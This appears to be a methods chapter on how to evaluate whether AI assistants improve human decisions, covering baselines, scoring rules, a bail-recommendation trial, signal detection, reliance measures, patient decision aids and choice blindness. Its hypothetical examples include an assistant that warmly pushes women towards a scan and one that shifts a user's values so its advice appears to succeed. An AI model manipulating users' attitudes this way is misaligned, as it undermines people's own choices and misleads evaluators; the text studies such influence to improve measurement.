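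### Matching the baseline to the claim

Researchers should write the claim out in full, including the words "compared with", and give the comparison group whatever comes after those words. Everything else should be the same for both groups, including the options, wording, defaults, time allowed and whether people give a first answer.

| Claim about the assistant | What the comparison group should do |
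|---|---|
| Having it changes what people choose, compared with having no help | Decide alone |
| Talking to it adds something, compared with reading the facts | Read the same facts in a balanced form |
| It informs people better or worse than looking things up | Use a search engine, with any AI summaries switched off or recorded |
| It is an acceptable substitute for existing advice | Consult the kind of human adviser people use now |
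| Its operator's instructions change what people choose | Talk to the same model without those instructions |
| It makes people change an answer they have already given | Answer twice, after the same delay, without it |

One baseline is not enough when people would do different things without the assistant. Some of a bank's customers would search the web before choosing a mortgage, some would see a broker and some would take the first offer, so the bank's assistant could improve the last group's decisions but make the others' worse.

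## Judging decisions that have a correct answer

A good comparison group shows what a bank's customers would have chosen without its assistant, but not which choices were better. To judge that, the researcher needs a standard. Some decisions can be judged against a fact that someone can eventually check, such as whether a flight left late or a mole was cancerous. The best mortgage for a family depends partly on what the family values, so judging that choice requires a different standard.

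Even when a question has a factual answer, researchers should not judge a choice solely by its outcome, because a sensible choice can turn out badly.

### What a well-defined decision problem needs

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, set out what an experiment has to specify before anyone can judge the decisions in it. There must be an uncertain *state* of the world, such as whether a flight will be delayed. The *prior* is the probability of each state before any information about the particular case arrives, and the *signal* is that information, such as an AI's prediction. The person also needs a set of possible *actions* and a *scoring rule* that says how good each action is in each state. In their flight example, the scores in dollars are:

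| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

A person who sees the signal *v* should use Bayes's rule to work out *q*(*θ*), the probability of each state *θ* given *v*. She should then pick the action *a* with the highest expected score, Σ *q*(*θ*) × *S*(*a*, *θ*). If *p* is the probability of a delay, booking scores 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and not booking scores −0.5 + 1.3*p*. Booking is therefore better when *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

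Suppose 30% of the flights in the study are delayed, and the AI predicts correctly for 80% of the delayed flights and 80% of the punctual ones. Out of 100 flights, it predicts a delay for 38, of which 24 are delayed (63%). It predicts punctuality for the other 62, of which 6 are delayed (10%). The best strategy with this signal is to book only when the AI predicts punctuality. Someone who follows it and books a flight that turns out to be delayed loses a dollar but still made the right decision given the prediction.

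Someone who uses the signal perfectly earns 34 cents per flight on average. Someone who knew which flights would be late would earn 59 cents. If the researcher used 59 cents as the standard, she would find a 25-cent shortfall in people who made no mistakes. A person with no signal should book every time, which earns 5 cents, so the AI's predictions are worth up to 29 cents per flight. When an AI assists a person who has their own signal, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers the value of the two signals together. A very accurate AI adds little if it only repeats what the person already knows.

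Hullman and colleagues separate several ways people can fall short of the 34 cents. People may have the wrong idea of how common delays are (prior loss), misread the display (receiver loss), or revise their beliefs too much or too little (updating loss). They may also reach the right probability and still pick the wrong action (optimization loss). These explanations suggest different remedies, but they only make sense if the person understood the task, so a researcher has to rule out confusion first.

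### When a study can call a decision flawed

Suppose only 5% of the flights are delayed, and the AI is as accurate as before. It predicts a delay for 23 flights in 100, but only 4 of those 23 (17%) are late. That is below the 36% threshold, so people should book these flights despite the prediction. With a 30% delay rate, they should have followed the same prediction. Participants who don't know the delay rate can't tell whether to book, and a researcher who then reports that they relied too much on the AI is blaming them for not knowing something they weren't told.

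This problem is common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least some conditions, and only 7 of those did so in every condition. Only 7 of the 39 judged participants by the same scoring rule they used to pay them. A study that pays for speed but grades for accuracy may record a sensible response to the pay as an error.

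The review has weaknesses. Two of its authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult cases, so most classifications rest on one person's reading. The review also reports that "at best" over 70% of the studies denied participants a fair chance, but that figure includes four studies whose papers gave too little detail to tell. If all four had informed their participants properly, the figure would be 25 out of 39, or 64%. The studies also predate today's chatbots.

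A study that falls short of the standard can still show that an assistant improved accuracy, provided it assigns people to the assistant at random and the assisted group answers more accurately. Hullman and colleagues accept that conclusion and reject only the further claim that people without the assistant decided badly. The conclusion about accuracy is often enough for someone asking whether an assistant helps. The standard matters when a researcher says that people "over-relied" on the assistant or that it "biased" them.

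One objection is that doctors and judges never receive a stated prior, because they bring their own knowledge. Hullman and colleagues reply that a study without one also tests whether participants' background beliefs match the data the researcher chose. They suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing them the AI's, and treating the decision as a choice between the two. This makes the problem well defined, but answering first can also make people resist advice, as radiologists did in a study by Fogliato and colleagues.

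### When the decision hides the answer

Outside the laboratory, the decision itself often determines which correct answers the researcher gets to see. This is called the selective-labels problem. If a judge releases a defendant, researchers can find out whether he commits another crime. If she demands bail and he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done if released. If she demanded bail from everyone and they all stayed in jail, her record would look perfect because she would never have released anyone who reoffended.

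The outcomes of similar defendants who were released may not be a reliable way to fill the gaps, because a judge may have seen a difference in the courtroom that is missing from the files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when this is possible, the data may only narrow performance down to a range. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with the same problem in neurological prognosis, where doctors' expectations affect which outcomes anyone observes. It applies the usual accuracy measures to cases whose outcome is certain, and for the rest relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

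*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare assisted and unassisted decisions without guessing any missing outcomes. It uses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system based on age and criminal history, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in some cases and not in others, depending on whether a digit of the case number was even.

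The aim is to compare two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Only the false negatives are visible. The counts below are for new crimes and come from Imai's (2024) slides, which are also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Share of cases | Without the score (943) | With the score (948) | Difference in points |
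|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% (211) | 21.3% (202) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% (494) | 53.1% (503) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% (238) | 25.6% (243) | +0.4 |

The false positives are somewhere in the bottom row, mixed with people who would have offended. Let *N* be the percentage of all defendants who would not offend if released on a signature bond. Because of the random assignment, *N* is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Everyone in *N* either got a signature bond and committed no crime, or got cash bail unnecessarily. The false positives are therefore *N* − 52.4 without the score and *N* − 53.1 with it. We don't know *N*, but it cancels when we subtract, so the score lowered false positives by 0.7 points. (One line of the published derivation has the sign of this step reversed, but the theorem that follows is correct.)

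The two changes add up to a fall in misclassification of about 1.7 points. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a standard error of about 3.7 points and a 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. The change was also not significant in the published analysis, which adjusts for case characteristics. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but the raw counts are consistent with either a useful improvement or real harm.

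The effect on the judge's decisions is much clearer. Her agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5% when she saw the score (the standard error of the difference was 2.0 points). Her overall use of cash bail barely changed because increases in some cases offset decreases in others. When the score recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 52% of cases if she saw the recommendation and 43% if she didn't. When it recommended a signature bond, she imposed cash bail in 11% of cases if she saw the recommendation and 15% if she didn't. The score therefore influenced the judge, but there is no good evidence that it helped her. A vendor who reported only the rise in agreement could have presented it as a success.

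One likely reason is that the advice was not very good. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the score alone would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. How much that matters depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is relative to a missed crime. They call this ratio *ℓ* and write the expected loss as the share of false negatives plus *ℓ* times the share of false positives. The data favour the judge over the score alone when *ℓ* is at least 1.78 and are inconclusive at lower values.

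The trial has several limitations. The analysis is interim and covers about 40% of the enrolled cases. It defines the correct decision only by what the person would do on a signature bond, although a judge may reasonably ask whether bail would prevent the crime. Of the 481 people who got cash bail, 110 were accused of a new crime anyway. The method also assumes that the score affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This is plausible when the defendant never hears about the score, but less plausible for a chatbot that helps a patient choose a treatment and then encourages her to stick to it, because the encouragement might improve her outcome even if her choice of treatment stays the same.

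### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Counting false positives and false negatives together can hide a change in how people decide. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell the cases apart from how much evidence she wants before saying yes.

Imagine that every scan gives a radiologist some amount of evidence for a tumour. Scans with tumours give more on average, but the two groups overlap. She says "tumour" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, two rates are enough to locate everything. The hit rate *H* is the share of tumours that she reports, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of healthy scans that she wrongly reports as tumours. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and the criterion, *c*, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

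*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. She says yes reluctantly if *c* is positive and readily if it is negative. Because *z* is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, researchers adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. The adjustment matters in short experiments. If there are five tumours to find, spotting all five instead of four raises the adjusted hit rate from 0.75 to 0.92 and lowers *c* by 0.35.

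The table compares two radiologists who each see scans that are half healthy and half with tumours. Losses are averaged per scan, with a loss of 1 for the less serious error and 0 for a correct answer.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | −0.43 |
| Loss if the errors cost the same | 0.20 | 0.22 |
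| Loss if a miss costs three times as much | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loss if a false alarm costs three times as much | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The two radiologists are almost equally good at telling the scans apart, and their accuracy is close (80% and 78%). But the second is clearly better if missing a tumour is the worse error, and clearly worse if unnecessary surgery is the main danger. If the first radiologist had worked alone and then adopted the second's threshold after getting an AI assistant, we couldn't tell from these rates whether the assistant had helped her.

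The theory does give a best threshold once someone has specified the costs and how common tumours are:

*c*\* = (1/*d′*) × ln [ (*P*(healthy) / *P*(tumour)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If half the scans have a tumour and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, *c*\* is −0.65, so even the second radiologist is a little too reluctant to report a tumour. If one scan in ten has a tumour and the two errors are equally bad, *c*\* is +1.31. The formula does not include the threshold people use without assistance.

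### Is a lower threshold a hidden bias?

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how different kinds of AI help affect the threshold. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had only the tools, a design Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven. The AI outputs came from GPT-4 and were correct 70% of the time.

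Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Its baseline in their statistical model was 1.16, and it fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with added exploration tools. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion fell by 0.09, which was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the standard of evidence and introduce a "hidden bias" that measures of accuracy miss.

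The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Three groups that received recommendations shifted in the same direction, and a researcher looking only at accuracy would have missed it. The shift matters even if the total number of errors stays the same, because the person falsely accused and the person overlooked are different people.

The word "bias" is harder to defend. A criterion of 1.16 is very conservative, and the largest fall only brings it to 0.82. People who saw recommendations were still reluctant to say a theme was present, but less so. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often a theme was present. Suppose sensitivity is 1 and half the puzzles contain the theme. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is 0, and moving from 1.16 to 0.82 raises accuracy from about 60% to 64%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as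 a miss, the best criterion is 1.10, and the same move makes the results slightly worse. Benk and Miller introduce their study with a forensic analyst identifying suspects, where false alarms are presumably the worse error. Their worry is reasonable in that setting, but they would need to argue for weighing the errors that way, because the threshold people use without AI is no more a standard of correctness than the choices they make without it.

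A person who uses advice well should adjust her threshold to each recommendation. If the AI is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and its errors are independent of hers, a recommendation of "present" multiplies the odds that a theme is present by 7/3. With a sensitivity of 1, her best threshold falls by 0.85 after that recommendation and rises by 0.85 after the opposite one. A single criterion calculated across all the puzzles does not show either shift, so it would be more informative to calculate one for each recommendation.

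The difference between the designs could also be due to chance. The criteria of the hypothesis-driven group and the group that saw only a recommendation differ by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the groups were of similar size. Benk and Miller also say that experts were just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were laypeople who differed in how much they knew about word puzzles, so it would be rash to apply the finding to forensic analysts.

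### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

The same theory can describe how people respond to advice. Two common measures are the switch fraction (how often people change their answer to match the AI's) and the weight of advice (how far they move towards it on a numerical scale). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these only describe how much people rely on the AI. Judging whether they should have done so requires measuring responses to helpful and unhelpful advice separately. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that made these separate measurements, excluding those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so there is less evidence about how professionals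 treat advice in their own field.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. It combines ten datasets with about 41,800 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People and the AI initially disagreed about a third of the time. In these cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates indicate that people were poor at telling good advice from bad (*d′* of about 0.43) and reluctant to take either (*c* of about 0.63).

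When people and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 62% of the time, while people ended up with the right answer about 52% of the time. They would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer. The low switch rate here mostly meant that people kept wrong answers, though someone worried about manipulation might see it as a sign of independent thinking.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. In their simulations, the procedure beat giving people the advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They attribute this mainly to people's inability to tell good advice from bad, but their pooled figures suggest that the threshold for siding with the AI mattered more. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those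 where it was wrong. This gives a *d′* of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 for people given the advice. The criterion, which measures the threshold, was −0.31 instead of 0.63. Pooling such different tasks can distort these values, so the comparison is rough.

Sorting advice by whether it turned out to be correct again makes the judgement depend partly on luck. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by asking what a rational person would have done with the same information. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients. In 50 routine cases the AI is right 90% of the time. In 50 unusual cases the AI is right 30% of the time and the doctor is right the other 70%. A doctor who can tell the two kinds apart should follow the AI in the routine cases and her own judgement in the unusual ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct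 diagnoses. She will follow wrong advice 5 times and reject correct advice 15 times. Under the usual definitions these count as over-reliance and under-reliance, although she could not have done better with the information she had.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Here the appropriate level is 50%. The lowest acceptable result is what she would get by always following either her own judgement or the AI's, whichever is better overall. Here that is the AI's, which gives 60 correct diagnoses. She can gain up to 20 more by combining her own judgement with the AI's. Guo and colleagues divide any shortfall from 80 into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

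| How the doctor uses the AI | Reliance level | Correct diagnoses | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it in routine cases only | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random half of each kind | 50% | 50 | 0 | 30 |

The doctor in the last row relies on the AI exactly as often as she should, yet she gets the worst result. She needs to know which cases the AI is good at, and warning her to trust it less would not help. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more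 than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss.

That result depends on how well the researchers know the best attainable score. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats each question's outcome as predictable from its content, because no two questions are alike. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on the best attainable score. It credits the rational person with some knowledge that nobody could have had, so it may exaggerate how badly real people discriminated. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) later extended the idea by measuring how much of the available information the person or the AI has left unused, which could show a designer what an explanation should point out.

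A researcher can also estimate the best attainable score before running a study, to see whether the task leaves any room for judgement. Guo and colleagues found almost no room for judgement in another experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Accepting every recommendation was close to the best policy, so a high acceptance rate could not show whether people had weighed the advice or deferred to it.

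## Judging decisions that depend on personal values

Whether someone should have a worn knee replaced depends partly on the patient, unlike whether a hotel review is fake, which has the same answer for every reader. Surgery usually relieves more pain than exercise and painkillers do, but recovery takes weeks and there is a small risk of serious complications. One patient may accept these drawbacks to walk without pain, while another with an identical X-ray would rather live with the pain. Doctors call this a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that several options are defensible and the best one depends on what the person values.

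The rate at which people agree with an assistant does not measure the quality of decisions that depend on personal values. Suppose 100 patients must choose between surgery and exercise, and by their own values surgery is right for 60 and exercise for 40. An assistant recommends surgery to everyone, and 90 follow the advice. At least 30 of them have chosen against their own values, so at most 70 of the 100 decisions are good. An assistant that guessed which way each patient was leaning and recommended that option would get an even higher agreement rate without helping anyone. One that explained both options and recommended neither would have no agreement rate. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't help either, because they require knowing which advice was wrong.

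### What patient decision aids achieve

Medicine has the most developed methods for judging such decisions. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a decision, gives the evidence on each option and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials of these aids, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information about the condition or no information.

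The table combines the review's pooled effects with the group averages in Henrard (2024), *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients*, a Belgian GP's appraisal of the review.

| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, values-congruent choice | 29.5% | 48.1% | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 28.1% | 53.2% | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
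| Knowledge, out of 100 | 58.6 | 70.3 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 25.7% | 18.8% | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |

There is strong evidence that decision aids increase people's knowledge, but weaker evidence that they help people choose in line with their values, because only 21 of the 209 trials measured that outcome. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, gives this as the reason for only moderate confidence in the result. Henrard adds that the reviewers lowered their rating because of possible publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Even with an aid, fewer than half of the participants made a choice that counted as both informed and consistent with their values.

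The aids also changed what people chose. According to Henrard, fewer people chose major non-urgent surgery or prostate cancer screening, and more chose colorectal cancer screening. Other choices stayed the same or moved in no consistent direction. Earlier pooled estimates put the reductions at about 14% for surgery and 12% for prostate screening, though the surgery figure was borderline statistically significant. The drop in surgery could mean that the aids put patients off it, or that some patients in usual care were agreeing to operations that did not suit them. The improvement in values-congruence suggests the second explanation but does not establish it, because the trials that counted operations were not necessarily the ones that measured values.

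The review also excluded interventions designed to promote a recommended option. Its results therefore apply to aids that were at least intended to be neutral, and are not evidence that an assistant that favours one option would help people in the same way.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) collaboration sets the criteria for neutrality. *Journey through the Decades*, a review of treatment for rectal cancer, summarises them as balanced information about the options, a clear account of risks and benefits, unbiased presentation of outcomes, a method for clarifying values, and guidance on communication. A balanced aid describes the good and bad features of every option in equal detail and gives their probabilities in the same form. If an aid gives the complication rate of one treatment as 2 in 100 and of another as 15 in 1,000, many readers will think the second is riskier,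 although it is safer. An aid should also avoid giving a survival rate for one option and a death rate for the other. A balanced aid will still make it plain when one option has more drawbacks.

A chatbot words its answer differently for each user and may drift towards one option as the conversation goes on, so a researcher has to check a sample of whole conversations before calling it balanced. A committee can check a leaflet just once because its text is the same for every reader.

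### How to calculate values-congruence

Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, define an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and leads to action. Their measure has eight questions on knowledge, four on attitude and a record of what the person did. Henrard counted 13 studies in the Cochrane review that used it.

The details vary between studies. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of a mid-pregnancy ultrasound scan, shows how researchers turn the answers into categories. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* gives the rule for combining the categories.

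1. Score knowledge. The Dutch women judged six statements as true or false, or said they did not know, which counted as wrong. Four correct answers were enough for "good" knowledge.
2. Score attitude. The women rated the scan from 1 to 5 on four scales, such as frightening to not frightening. The total could run from 4 to 20. Above 14 was a positive attitude and below 10 a negative one.
3. Record whether the person had the test. If it is too early to know, the researcher records whether she intends to.
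4. Combine the three. A choice is informed if the person has good knowledge and either a positive attitude and the test, or a negative attitude and no test. Every other combination counts as uninformed.

The rate of values-congruent choices in each group is the share of people who pass step 4. The assistant's effect is the assisted group's rate minus the unassisted group's rate.

That difference depends on where the researcher draws the lines. Suppose 80% of an assisted group get at least four of the six statements right and 30% get at least five, compared with 60% and 40% of an unassisted group. The assistant appears to have improved knowledge if the pass mark is four, but reduced it if the pass mark is five. A pass mark of four is also fairly lenient, since someone guessing "true" or "false" each time would reach it about a third of the time (22 chances in 64). *Operationalizing and Measuring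 Informed Choice in Health Care*, an umbrella review, records similar complaints about cut-offs and adds that the original measure ignores whether people thought the decision over. The Dutch study included a measure of deliberation for this purpose. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, avoided cut-offs by reporting knowledge and attitude as scores.

People without a clear attitude are another difficulty. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* excluded the 56 of 275 women who had a neutral attitude from its calculation of informed choice. Doing the same when comparing assisted and unassisted decisions could be a serious mistake, because undecided people are probably the easiest for an assistant to influence. If the assistant gives half of them a positive attitude, those people stay in the assisted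 group's figures while their counterparts drop out of the unassisted group's. The two groups are then no longer comparable, even with random assignment. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and report the neutral group separately.

That study reports that 188 women (68%) acted in line with their attitude, but that only 31 of the 219 with a clear attitude (14%) made an informed choice. If correct, the 14% is a striking example of how much the knowledge requirement matters, but it should be checked before anyone relies on it. Among those 219 women, 188 acted in line with their attitude and 31 acted against it, and the study also counts 188 as uninformed and 31 as informed. The match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that a table was mislabelled.

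In some groups, most people already choose in line with their values, so a decision aid can't improve the match much. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that measured whether choices matched values. The rates were 94.2% with the aid and 92.7% without it, which is no clear difference. Even a perfect aid could have raised the unaided rate by only about seven percentage points.

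A more basic problem for studies of AI assistants is that "attitude" in this measure means attitude to the test itself, which researchers usually record after people have used the aid. Suppose 100 women all have good knowledge, and half of them start with a positive attitude to a scan. Without an assistant, 40 of the 50 who favour the scan have it and 35 of the 50 who don't favour it stay away, so 75 choices are congruent. Another 100 similar women use an assistant that keeps telling them warmly how easy and reassuring the scan is. It wins over 40 of the 50 who were against the scan. All 90 who now favour the scan have it, and 5 of the remaining 10 stay away, so 95 choices are congruent.

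With the assistant, 95 of the 100 choices are congruent with the women's attitudes after the conversation, but only 55 are congruent with the attitudes they started with, 20 fewer than without the assistant. The standard measure uses the later attitudes, so an assistant that moves attitudes and choices together will always seem to do a great deal of good. A good result is reassuring only if the researcher also knows why the attitudes moved.

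### Which judgement to use as the standard

The assistant cannot have influenced values that people state before they use it, but those values may rest on mistakes. A patient might say he would do anything to avoid knee surgery because he expects six months on crutches, when he would really need about six weeks. If he learns this and chooses surgery, judging him by his earlier statement would count a well-informed change of mind as a failure. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking about outcomes instead of options, for example how much six weeks on crutches would bother him. His answer still applies once he learns how long he would need them. But it may be unstable, because people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, as Slovic showed.

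The obvious remedy is to judge the decision against what the person would choose if fully informed. A researcher can't observe that directly, but she can approximate it by giving another group a thorough, balanced briefing, plenty of time and a chance to ask questions, and recording what they choose. This works better for groups than for individuals. If 70% of well-briefed patients choose surgery, it doesn't follow that any particular patient should, and an assistant that led exactly 70% of its users to choose surgery might have led the wrong ones to it. Comparing people who gave similar answers about what matters to them helps somewhat. The researcher also has to decide which facts belong in the briefing and in what order, so the standard partly reflects her own judgement.

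Another approach is to let people judge the result for themselves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that nudges, which change how options are presented but leave every option open, are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein later conceded that this standard is ambiguous. It is clear enough when a person already knows what she wants, as when a satnav helps her reach an address she has typed in. It also works fairly well for people who want to control themselves, such as a smoker who would welcome help in quitting. It is less clear for people who would be content with whichever option they were nudged towards, or whose preference was created by the nudge.

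Suppose one assistant promotes knee surgery and another promotes exercise, and both groups of patients later say they are glad of the advice. Both assistants pass the test, although they gave similar people opposite advice. Randomly assigning people to opposite recommendations can at least show how common it is for people to be glad of whichever one they receive. For these cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people typically pick when they have to choose actively, which again raises the problem of the well-briefed group.

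A person endorses a decision on reflection if she considers why she made it and still approves. This is a stricter standard than being content with the decision. Philosophers often favour some version of it, and it seems a fair way to respect people's own judgement. However, it assumes that people can tell whether a choice was their own.

### Endorsing a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. Many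 gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar in 2012 with moral questions, which suggests that inattention may not fully explain the result with strangers' faces, even though people care little about rating them. They secretly reversed the meaning of statements in a questionnaire that people had just filled in, and slightly more than half of the participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. In a later experiment with faces, people who saw the same pairs again became more likely to choose the face that the trick had assigned to them, apparently because defending the choice had made them prefer it.

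The face experiment gives a rough estimate of how strongly an endorsement suggests that a choice was the person's own. Suppose a researcher initially puts that probability at 50%. If people always endorse their own choices and also endorse 74% of those that were not theirs, an endorsement raises the probability to only about 57%. An objection is much stronger evidence that the choice was not theirs, because under these assumptions people never object to their own choices. The 74% may well be too high for decisions such as surgery, which people think about for weeks. A researcher could measure the rate for her own task by showing some participants an altered record of their choice and correcting it straight afterwards.

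*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) suggests that when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, she should be able to recognise its actions as something she would or could have done herself. A user who fails to recognise an action has good grounds for complaint. But if people recognise photographs they rejected as their own choices, an assistant could pass this test quite often while acting against what they wanted.

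These experiments don't justify ignoring endorsement altogether, because the experimenters deceived people about what they had chosen. The user of an assistant normally knows what she chose and may be mistaken only about why. Her endorsement is still some evidence if she can say what would have changed her mind and if she keeps to the choice after hearing the best case against it. Whether she regrets the choice at follow-up is further evidence.

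### When the assistant changes the values

So far we have assumed that the person's values are fixed, though they may be measured with error. Judging her decisions is harder when the assistance changes what she cares about.

Take a woman who is deciding whether to accept a promotion. Her present job scores 5 out of 10 for pay and 8 for free time, and the promotion scores 9 and 3. If *w* is the weight she gives to pay, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to free time, then

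promotion = 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*)

present job = 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

The promotion is better for her if *w* is above 5/9, or about 56%. At first she gives pay a weight of 40%. After three months of talking to a career assistant, she gives it 80% and accepts the promotion. Suppose the weight would settle at 50% if she spent a few weeks away from the assistant to think.

| Values used as the standard | Weight on pay | Promotion | Present job | Was accepting it better? |
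|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 5.4 | 6.8 | No |
| Later | 80% | 7.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Both at once | 40% and 80% | | | Not by both |
| After further reflection | 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 | No |

The case for using the earlier values is that the assistant under investigation did not shape them, so its operator cannot have arranged for them to match the outcome. That does not make them purer. Schiller and colleagues describe the self as relational, meaning that preferences arise through dealings with other people and with technology instead of being there from the start. On that view, the woman's original 40% was also a product of influences, perhaps a tired parent or a previous boss. The drawback of using the earlier values is that they leave no room for the person to change. Suppose a heavy gambler comes to care about his children's future after long conversations with an assistant. By his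 earlier values he is now worse off because he gambles less, a verdict few people would accept.

Judging by the later values avoids this and respects the person as she is now, but it also rewards the assistant for changing her values instead of helping her choose better. If the assistant persuaded her to care only about pay, the promotion would score 9, though the job itself would be no better. If it persuaded her to care only about free time, her present job would score 8.

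Requiring a choice to be better by both sets of values blocks that move but can still allow a change. For example, a promotion with one day off a week that scores 7 for both pay and free time is worth 7.0 whatever the weights are, which beats her present job by both her earlier and her later values. But the rule is so cautious that the assistant gets no credit for the gambler's reform, and whenever the two sets of values disagree, the rule favours whatever the person was already doing.

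Further reflection seems like the natural way to decide between the woman's earlier and later values. In the example it favors the earlier ones, but it would have favored the later ones if the weight had settled at 60%, and nobody can know in advance where it will settle. The result also depends on the conditions of the reflection. If she thinks things over with the same assistant, the assistant can influence her conclusion. If she does so after a year in the new job, her answer will partly reflect her larger mortgage and new colleagues. The best time to ask her is probably after a break from the assistant but before she has signed anything.

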